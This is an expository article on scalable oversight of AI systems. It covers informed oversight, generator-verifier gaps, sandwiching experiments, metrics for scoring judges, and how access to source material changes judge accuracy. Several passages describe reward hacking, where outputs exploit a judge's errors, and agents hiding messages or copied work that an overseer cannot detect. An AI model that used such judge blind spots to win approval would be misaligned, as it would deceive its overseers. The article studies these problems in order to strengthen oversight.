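# When an overseer needs only a local knowledge advantage over the system it checks

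## What does it mean to know more about one question but less overall?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Developers need this supervision when they decide whether to use a system's output and when they collect labels or rewards to train it further. In both cases, an overseer, which can be a person or a model, decides whether an output such as an essay, a program or a diagnosis is acceptable.

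An overseer has to judge whether one output is acceptable, and its ability in other areas matters only so far as it helps with that judgment. Comparisons between an overseer and a system usually start instead from general ability, meaning knowledge and reasoning across many fields. For example, a tenant might ask a language model to write a letter to a landlord. The model has far more housing law to draw on, but the tenant knows when the lease began and can confidently reject a letter that gives a different date. The tenant may well miss an error in a legal citation.

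The tenant has a local knowledge advantage on the date. An overseer has this kind of advantage when they know enough about one specific question to judge it correctly, whatever their general ability. The same overseer can have the advantage for one sentence of a letter and lack it for the next.

### General ability is neither sufficient nor necessary

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how an overseer can be more intelligent than the agent it trains and still misjudge the agent's work. In his example, the overseer is training the agent to write original fiction, and the agent copies from an existing book. The overseer, though a better reader and writer than the agent, likes the result and rewards it. To catch the copying, it would have to search every book the agent might have drawn on. Christiano named this the informed oversight problem. The process that produces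 an output can contain information about the output's quality, and an overseer that sees only the output lacks that information.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, frames the problem in terms of rewards. A strong agent B wants outputs y with a high value U(y), and gives a weak agent A a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of that value. As long as A has no information that would improve B's estimate, A gets the most reward by producing what B really wants. A single fact that A knows and B doesn't can remove this incentive. Suppose B wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't detect them. B then has to give every cat picture the same reward, so it either rewards pictures that contain messages or fails to reward clean ones.

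*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes this more generally, treating perception as dividing the possible states of the world into groups whose members the observer cannot tell apart. For an overseer that has only the text, an original story and a skilfully copied one can fall into the same group. It must treat them alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Having the book the story was copied from would help the overseer tell them apart, but thinking harder about the text would not.

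Some of these cases are easy to fix. In another Arbital example, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and B cannot tell whether any full solution contains that part. A can settle this by showing the full solution. A comment on the entry notes that the cat pictures have no similar fix. Extracting a message proves that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. Copied fiction has the same problem as the cat pictures. The evidence that would settle the question counts against the agent's own work, and an agent that earns its reward through approval gains nothing by volunteering it.

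General superiority is not necessary for knowing more about one question either. For example, a person can multiply the primes 7,919 and 104,729 on paper in a minute to get 829,348,951, but someone who starts from the product and tries one prime after another reaches 7,919 only on the thousandth try. A computer can multiply primes of several hundred digits in an instant, but no published method lets a conventional computer recover them from their product in any practical time. A schoolchild who chose two such primes therefore knows something that a brilliant mathematician, given only the product, does not. A child who did not choose them can still check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication.

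### Knowing more, knowing everything relevant, knowing enough

An overseer can be "well informed" about an output in at least three different senses, and arguments about oversight often shift between them.

The weakest guarantee is that the overseer knows more about the question than the system does. A professor of literature may know more than the agent about plot, style and the history of the genre, and so know more overall about whether a story is good. But if the agent copied the story, and the only thing it knows that the professor doesn't is the title of the original book, the professor still gives the wrong verdict.

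A far more demanding standard asks that the overseer know everything relevant that the system knows. This is what informed oversight would require, and Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define it. It will not do to ask that the overseer's beliefs be more accurate on every single quantity, since learning a true fact nearly always shifts some other belief in the wrong direction. Christiano's definition relies on trust instead. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be the expectations of two parties and 𝔼 those of an observer. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², as seen by that observer, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs

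𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two parties' beliefs, its best guess at X is still what it expects the first party to believe. As far as the observer can tell, an overseer that dominates the system in this sense cannot fall for a trick that the system knows about. But the overseer can still be wrong without being deceived. For example, if it and the system share a false belief about a drug, it will approve bad medical advice.

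The remaining standard, which defines a local knowledge advantage, is that the overseer has the facts and skills needed to rule correctly. The child who multiplies two factors meets it without knowing how the system found them. The word "advantage" is slightly misleading, because the overseer need not know more than the system even on the question at hand.

Debate, a protocol in which two models argue against each other before a judge, requires no more than this of the judge, who does not have to know what the debaters know. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how an opponent has to find the false claim and bring the dispute to a point that the judge can verify. The judge may still need to know a lot to do so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018), which proposed the protocol, warns that sophisticated arguments will rest on concepts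 the judge cannot understand. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) notes that, in the worst case, a judge can decide only when one side has supplied positive proof. Christiano hopes for more from debate, that a long enough exchange between ideal debaters could dominate the beliefs of a simpler computation, but this hope concerns the whole procedure, including the debaters, and does not change the judge's task.

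An overseer can learn enough in several ways. Checking an answer may take less skill than producing it, a difference that researchers measure in models as the generator-verifier gap. The overseer may have information that the system lacks, such as the date of a lease. Another model may find an error and point to it. Or the overseer may check only some of the work and set the penalty for a detected fault high enough to make up for the faults it misses. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* builds its proposal around this last method.

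### Outputs chosen to win approval

So far the overseer has only had to judge a given output. But when developers train a system on a judge's verdicts, an approval counts as a high reward and a rejection as a low one, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded kinds of output more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for instance, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled eight verdicts on each answer and averaged them, so six approvals out of eight earned a reward of 0.75.

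The overseer's verdicts must therefore stay right even on outputs that training or search has selected because they win approval. Accuracy on ordinary outputs does not establish this. Suppose a judge wrongly approves only 2% of wrong answers, and its mistakes on different answers are independent. If a system that cannot solve a problem writes 100 different wrong answers, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A process that keeps whatever the judge approves will then keep a wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

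Only some local advantages hold up when an agent searches for answers that will pass the check. The child's check by multiplication works against any opponent, because a wrong pair of factors never gives the right product. A reader who relies on a sense that a story feels original can be fooled, since the agent can try many ways of disguising its source and keep the one that passes.

### How researchers score an overseer

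To measure how often an overseer rules correctly, researchers compare its verdicts on many outputs with the ground truth, which is the correct verdict for each output, known independently of the overseer. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the obvious summary but can be badly misleading.

A judge is an overseer that gives a verdict on an answer. Suppose a judge receives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and approves them all without reading them. Its accuracy is 90%, yet every wrong answer passes. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging the share of right answers approved (100%) and the share of wrong answers rejected (0%), which gives 50%, the same as a coin toss. A second judge reads the answers and approves 81 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is slightly lower, at 89%, but its balanced accuracy is 85%.

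| | Approves everything | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, of 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong answers approved, of 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.56 |

The careful judge is slightly less accurate than the other because it rejects nine right answers, but it also rejects eight of the ten wrong ones.

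The F1 score measures performance on one kind of verdict at a time. For approvals, precision is the share of approved answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge approves. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for approvals with the F1 for rejections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose macro-F1 because judges that default to one verdict score too well on accuracy.

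The Matthews correlation puts all four possible outcomes into one number. Write TP for right answers approved, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers approved and FN for right answers rejected. The correlation is then

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the verdicts have no linear relation to the truth. Kenton and colleagues used it to track a judge during training because it falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. They used a falling value as their working definition of reward hacking.

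Neither number separates the two kinds of mistake as clearly as a developer might want. A false positive, a wrong answer that the overseer approves, does more damage in training than the rejection of a good answer. Elasky and colleagues explain that false positives teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. False positives are therefore worth examining separately.

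Any such score also describes performance only on the questions researchers used to measure it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites an audit by Norman and colleagues (2026) in which a judge ranked near the top on one benchmark and far lower on another. One would expect this if judging well depends heavily on knowledge of the particular task.

### Sandwiching

All of these measures assume that somebody knows which answers are right, but perhaps nobody does when a system outperforms every human expert. Sandwiching simulates that situation while experts can still check the results. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested choosing a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looking for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of the post's examples, people who know English but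 hardly any French supervise a model that translates between the two, and may have only a dictionary to help them. Their judgments are measured against those of people fluent in both languages.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires, but nobody can rely on it to do the task well. The non-experts work with the model, without any help from the experts, until they are convinced that its performance is satisfactory. The experts then examine the result and determine whether that confidence was justified.

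Their first trial was simpler than the full design. Participants could chat with a fixed model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. Working alone, people averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. The model's best results were 66% and 67%. People using the model reached 75% and 77%, still well below the published estimates for experts of 90% and 93.5%.

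The participants' notes describe how they used local advantages. On QuALITY, they didn't have time to read the whole story, so they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the text. MMLU had no text to search, so some participants asked the model separately whether each answer choice was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, and looked for inconsistencies.

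The trial was small, with four participants counted on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each group for doing better unaided than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, feedback that an overseer of a superhuman system would not have. Participants often knew enough to answer correctly, but they were much worse at recognizing when they did not. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU.

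What a sandwiching result means also depends on how researchers weaken the overseer. A time limit or a hidden document takes information away but, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes, leaves the judge's reasoning intact. This differs from using a judge that cannot follow the argument even with every document available. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) separates the two conditions, and tests for a capability gap by using judges without expertise in the topics and measuring their accuracy before the debate. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a mixed case in which a user who wants a piece of software has intentions that the model can only infer, but cannot fully specify them or reliably verify the model's output.

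Sandwiching requires a group of people who are better at the task than the model, and no such group exists once the model beats every human. Cotra guessed that methods which had worked for people at several levels of ability, and in several fields, would probably keep working a little beyond the best human, provided that nobody had built the experts' knowledge into the tools. One reader of the post was less hopeful, and compared the problem to getting a contract from a lawyer, where the business owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law. People have had centuries to solve that problem, yet the reader still expected an owner who also knew the law to get a much better contract.

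## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it because the producer has to search through many candidates, while the checker receives only one. A person solving a Sudoku has to try many numbers in many squares, but can check a finished grid by looking at each row, column and box once. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives this example and also notes that the code behind a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to write, yet a visitor can quickly see whether the site works. An overseer may therefore be able to judge an answer that they could never have found.

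Computer scientists study the difference between checking an answer and producing it with problems such as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. A typical condition is "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₉ is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far too many to try. Checking one proposed combination takes a single pass through the list.

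3-SAT belongs to NP, roughly the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can also find those solutions quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would reveal little about checking in general, because every problem in NP has a quick check by definition. Many tasks that people want to delegate, such as writing good advice, have no such check.

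### Measuring the gap in language models

A check that is easy in principle may still be too hard for a particular model. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore defined the generator-verifier gap as something researchers can measure. Let f be the model that writes answers and J(f) their average score, for instance the share that are right. A verifier g rates each answer without access to the ground truth, giving a rating u_g, and a rule w turns each rating into a weight. In the simplest case, w keeps the answers that g approves and drops the rest. Write f[w(u_g)] for the answers of f after this reweighting. The gap is then

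gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f).

If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of those the verifier approves are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model could improve by filtering its own work. In oversight, f is usually the system and g is a weaker overseer. A strong model may be much better at checking proofs than at writing them, but that does not help an overseer who cannot follow the proofs.

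Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. A stronger verifier widened the gap between generation and verification, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its errors were harder to detect. When a small model checked a larger one, the gap was not always positive.

They also tried 288 Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, got 9% of its answers right, and filtering added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version got 2% right and gained nothing from filtering, although checking a grid that small only requires applying a few simple rules. Far stronger models have since replaced these, but the comparison still shows that a given checker may be unable to do a check that is simple in principle.

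An overseer can be unreliable even when the gap is large. About three quarters of the Sudoku answers that the largest model kept were still wrong. A useful overseer may also have only a small gap, because even a perfect checker can't produce a gap of more than one percentage point when the system is already right 99% of the time.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

Formal proof is the clearest case in which a checker needs almost no general ability. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small core program, tests whether each step follows from the rules. The kernel could not discover an interesting theorem, but it can check a proof of any length from any author.

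In October 2026 an OpenAI model used this route to overturn a belief about 3-SAT itself. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, meaning that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm could solve every problem within 2^(εn) steps. The model found an algorithm whose running time the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, puts at roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n grows without limit, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(εn) steps for every ε > 0. But √log n grows very slowly and is below 4 even at a million variables, so solving 3-SAT this way still takes vastly longer than checking a solution.

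No person had proved this result, and many researchers had based work on the assumption that it was false. If the proof of such a result is written in Lean, nobody has to trust the model, because Lean's kernel can check every step.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement says what they meant. For the 3-SAT result, they would have to read the definitions of a 3-SAT problem, an algorithm and a running time. If the definition of an algorithm allowed it to look up the answer to any 3-SAT problem in one step, the "refutation" would be trivial to prove and Lean would accept the proof, but the result would not apply to real computers. People also need to see which assumptions the proof uses, which Lean can list. An expert may need some care to read the definitions, but they do not get longer when the proof does.

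Outside mathematics, writing the statement to be proved can be the hard part. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). In one of his examples, a contractor delivers a large piece of code. Wentworth argues that writing down formally what the code should do takes at least as much work as writing the code, and the customer often doesn't know exactly what they want. In another, an AI system gives him a proof that one refrigerator is the best choice by his own long-term values. Even if the logic were valid, the proof would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct.

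### Mathematics in ordinary language

Most proofs that language models write are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge such proofs. They collected 200 solutions that three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote for 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps and passed 58%. They rejected a step if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification.

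Each model also checked its own solutions. For every problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share of steps on which its verdict matched the mathematicians' (the verification rate). For all three models, the verification rate was higher on all but a few problems.

A verification rate above the solve rate is encouraging, but it is easy to achieve. A model that approved every step would judge only the right steps correctly, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 steps are right, and the model rejects 10 of the 40 wrong steps and 4 of the right ones. Its verification rate is 66%, compared with a solve rate of 60%, but it has still approved 30 wrong steps.

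Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong steps, shows larger differences between checkers. The table lists it for five of the 29 models tested, each judging solutions from all three generators. A solution counts as right only if every step is right.

| Checker | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75% | 84% |
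| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54% | 57% |

gpt-oss-20B, a small model that anyone can download, judged whole solutions by much larger models almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This is the best evidence here that a weaker model can oversee stronger ones. Some of its verdicts may have been right for the wrong reason, since a checker gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the step it marks as wrong is sound.

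The weakest checkers failed by approving nearly everything. Checkers ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some solving ability may be necessary for checking. All three leading models caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, while Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. Song and colleagues had found the same pattern, which is unfavourable for oversight, on easier problems.

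Checking also took time. gpt-oss-120B, a larger relative of the small model, did much better when it could reason at length before giving its verdict. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B barely helped. The mathematicians spent more than 500 hours on the 200 solutions, including several rounds of review. That is over two and a half hours per solution, while Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most about 15 minutes to write one. Checking can therefore require less skill than the original work and still take the overseer longer than the work took the system.

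### Facts and stories

Checking a fact from memory is probably no easier than recalling it, because there are no steps to check. Someone who doesn't know a country's capital can't work out whether a suggested city is right by examining it. On 3,610 trivia questions, Song and colleagues found almost no gap between checking answers and producing them. Each Qwen-2 model improved by less than one percentage point when it filtered its own answers.

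Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, used a different set-up and found a clear gap between recognizing an answer and producing it. They trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, then asked them either to name the cure or to say whether a proposed cure was right. In all four model families tested, the models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged their ability to produce the answer much more than their ability to recognize it.

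The size of the gap depended on how much the models had read about a fact. With very little exposure they could neither recognize nor produce the answer, with more they could only recognize it, and with enough they could do both. Davidson and colleagues found the same three stages in commercial models by asking about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If two people propose different scores for a game, one of them correct, and GPT 5.4 judges each separately, it accepts only the correct one in 70% of cases, only the incorrect one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

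The two studies probably differ because their candidate answers came from different sources. When a model can't answer a question, it tends to generate guesses that it also rates as plausible, so having it filter them helps little. It may still recognize the right answer when someone else supplies it. An overseer is in that position when the system it checks is right. When the system is wrong, the overseer's success depends largely on how plausible the error is.

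Outdated answers are especially hard to reject. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. Commercial models made a milder form of this error with weekly music charts. They were more likely to accept the wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

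A model can be better at choosing stories than at writing them, even though creative writing has no ground truth. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and pick the overall winner. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred these winners to single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. GPT-5.2's judgments stand in for ground truth here, so the result depends on how far one trusts them. After Motwani and colleagues trained the smaller model using its own comparisons, human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. A fixed list of criteria worked less well as a reward, because training soon raised the score without making the stories consistently better.

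### Where the gap disappears or reverses

Suppose the schoolchild from the previous section, who multiplies two large primes, is asked for a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The child can produce one with a single multiplication. If the primes are large enough, a checker who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Producing the answer is then easier than checking it, but the child can reverse this by also handing over the two factors.

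Checking can also be harder than producing in the theory of formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Anyone can produce a valid string by applying the rules at random, but deciding whether a given string is valid ranges from easy to impossible, depending on the type of grammar. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, warns against concluding that producing is easier in general. Producing a string that meets a further demand, such as expressing a particular meaning, can be as hard as checking one, or harder. In Peyrichou's view, the real difference is that a producer may be free to choose simple strings, while a checker has to handle whatever strings it is given.

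Language models once looked like a counterexample to the idea that checking is easier. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model was better than people at writing a correct response but worse at picking the correct one from a list. In one summarization task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

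These models are now outdated. The main comparison was between models and people, so it does not show that the models were worse at checking than at writing in absolute terms. The result was even encouraging for human overseers, because people stayed accurate on the subtle cases that misled GPT-4.

### Christiano and Wentworth on checking in general

Researchers disagree about how often checking work is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano thinks it is easier for most of the work people delegate. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. If the same holds for AI, people can delegate difficult work to it, including AI safety research, and check the results.

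Wentworth thinks this is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he expects that close research into almost anything in his house, such as the keyboard, the desk or the refrigerator, would reveal flaws he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expects delegated safety research to go wrong in the same way, because the people ordering it don't know what to look for.

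Christiano and Wentworth are to some extent defending different claims. Christiano argues that a buyer can assess a refrigerator with less effort than it takes to build a better one, while Wentworth's examples concern whether buyers notice everything that matters to them. Both points hold for a buyer who could never build a refrigerator and doesn't notice that this one wastes electricity. They also hold for Wei's website, where visitors can see that the pages load but not that the site leaks their passwords.

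The disagreement is sharper when someone is trying to hide a flaw. An attacker needs only one weakness in a program, but a reviewer who wants to certify the program has to examine all of it. Christiano accepts that this is hard, but replies that a weakness is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, and that AI systems can point it out. He looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. An overseer can also send back anything too obscure to assess and ask for a plainer version, as with the two prime factors. The size of the generator-verifier gap has turned out not to predict whether a critic model helps a judge in practice, however.

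Wentworth answers that people would not know about flaws they cannot recognize, so a lack of known examples proves little. Christiano suggests looking instead for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that require special expertise. If such flaws were common, that would suggest even harder ones exist.

The experiments support parts of both positions. Formal proof supports Christiano's position most strongly, and *Hard2Verify* shows that checking has some advantage even without a formal checker. But the weaker checkers in *Hard2Verify* approved almost everything, including the mistakes they were asked to find, which is how Wentworth expects unskilled delegators to behave. No benchmark can test Wentworth's broader claim directly, because a benchmark contains only errors that someone has found.

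In one of Wentworth's examples, a hundred workers each build one part of a product, and the product fails if any part is faulty. After it fails, the worker who built one connector can't tell whether that connector was to blame. No amount of skill or thought would let anyone work this out from the finished product alone. The worker needs more information, such as a separate test of the connector.

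Whether checking is generally easier than producing matters less for a particular overseer than the dispute suggests. A proof may take ten years to find and only one to check, but an overseer with an afternoon still cannot check it. An overseer who can work out an answer unaided can judge a proposed one by comparing the two, even if checking saves no effort.

### When right answers are rare

Most of the answers a good checker approves can still be wrong if right answers are rare. Suppose a checker approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 95%, higher than any model achieved in *Hard2Verify*. The table shows the results when it judges 10,000 answers from each of two systems, one that is right 10% of the time and one that is right 1% of the time.

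| | 10% right | 1% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong answers approved | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 68% | 16% |

In general, if a share p of candidates is right, and the checker approves a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, then

P(right | approved) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, the rate at which the checker approves right answers divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones. Here that ratio is 19. Odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, but odds of 1 to 99 only become 19 to 99. For 95% of approved answers to be right in the second case, the checker could approve only about one in 2,000 wrong answers. With the same checker, the generator-verifier gap falls from 58 points in the first case to 15 in the second.

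This limits a popular way of getting better answers, sampling from a model repeatedly until a checker approves one. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, without making the approved answer more likely to be right. If each attempt at a question has a 1% chance of being right, the first approved answer has a 16% chance of being right, whether it comes on the third attempt or the three-hundredth.

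Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. The checker was a set of ordinary unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A much larger set of tests supplied the ground truth. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

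Among programs that passed, those by weaker models were more often wrong. The formula predicts some of this, since weaker models have a lower p. For several of them, the share of passing programs that were right was below the first-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no number of attempts could have raised their accuracy to that level.

Across a set of tasks, allowing more attempts can even worsen the results. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an approved program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even when computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try at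 all. At lower penalties, the best limit varied a lot between models, and for some the errors built up only slowly.

A second check helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If two checkers with the rates above erred independently, the odds that an answer passing both was correct would be multiplied by 361, and the 16% would become 78%. Real checkers' mistakes overlap more than this. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three different kinds of check by the largest Qwen-2 model, the gap on school mathematics problems was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

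A proof checker avoids the problem because it approves no wrong proofs. This means b is zero and every approved proof is right, even if only one in a million of the system's attempts is correct. The checker may reject some valid proofs, for instance when it runs out of time, but the system can then try again.

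## What information can put a weaker overseer ahead?

A teaching assistant who has forgotten most of their calculus can still mark a calculus exam if the lecturer gives them the answers. Without the answers, they would have to solve each problem themselves and would probably accept some wrong solutions. An overseer may already have the information it needs, like the tenant who knows when the lease began. In other cases somebody has to supply information such as an answer key, a set of tests, the source document for a summary, or a record of how the system reached its answer.

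### What ability cannot make up for

An overseer that cannot tell an original story from a skilfully copied one has to treat them alike. Let q be the probability that it approves either of them. It then approves the original with probability q and rejects the copy with probability 1 − q, so its balanced accuracy on the pair is

[q + (1 − q)] / 2 = 50%.

A more capable overseer may choose a different q, but it still does no better than a coin toss.

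*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an AI system how much it costs on average to put a second floor on a home. After looking up three passages, the system replied that it could not work out a figure from them. Another model, acting as judge, checked the reply three times without seeing the passages and found nothing wrong. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. The reply would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost, and nothing in its wording showed that they did.

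To describe how much a judge needs to know, Kumar and colleagues adapt a condition from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Let w be the material that an output has to respect, such as the three passages, and let a(y, w) record whether output y is acceptable given w. If h(w) is what the judge learns about w, this is enough when

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y.

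The judge only needs to tell two versions of the material apart when they call for different verdicts. To rule on the reply about the second floor, for example, it just has to know whether the passages give a cost.

In practice, two cases rarely look exactly the same. A judge that knows how builders quote prices might suspect that at least one of three passages on the subject would mention a figure. The 50% limit applies only when nothing in the output or the overseer's memory distinguishes the cases, so researchers have to measure how much such hints help.

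### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak at Hosho gave judges the same outputs with and without the material they were based on, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. They used seven public datasets with ground truth. Two of these allow the clearest comparison between three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8), because the scoring needs no further interpretation.

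On RAGTruth, which contains the reply about the second floor, the judges had to quote the faulty parts of 300 answers. Each judge's F1 score combines the share of marked errors it quoted with the share of its quotations that were marked errors. On LLM-AggreFact, the judges said whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the three judges.

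| | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, F1 | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| RAGTruth, share of error-free text flagged | 73% to 80% | 25% to 57% |
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 56.5% to 58.7% | 77.5% to 79.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three judges, scored 0.217 on RAGTruth without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. Opus also costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest. A far better judge might pick up more hints than these three did, and Kumar and colleagues claim only that scores without the source plateau over a narrow range of models.

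Without the source, the judges flagged almost everything. On a set of news summaries, one judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the original article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it also found slightly fewer errors. The article helped mostly by preventing false alarms.

This tendency to flag everything also makes one of the study's results hard to interpret. On a larger set of RAGTruth answers, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91% when a small model checked whether each complaint described the marked error. Under a stricter rule that counted only overlap between the judge's quotations and the marked text, the judge scored 95% without the source and 92% with it. Quotations that cover most of an answer will overlap with nearly any error in it.

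When the judge without the source passages was given a tool for finding contradictions within an answer, the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. The erroneous answers were mostly self-consistent and contradicted only the passages.

The source does not always help. On long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 69% to 70%, apparently because the judge could not make use of so much text. On translations from English into two other languages, it lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points. Kumar and colleagues think it drew the judge's attention to the meaning and away from mistakes in a language the judge reads less well.

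### A tenth of the source

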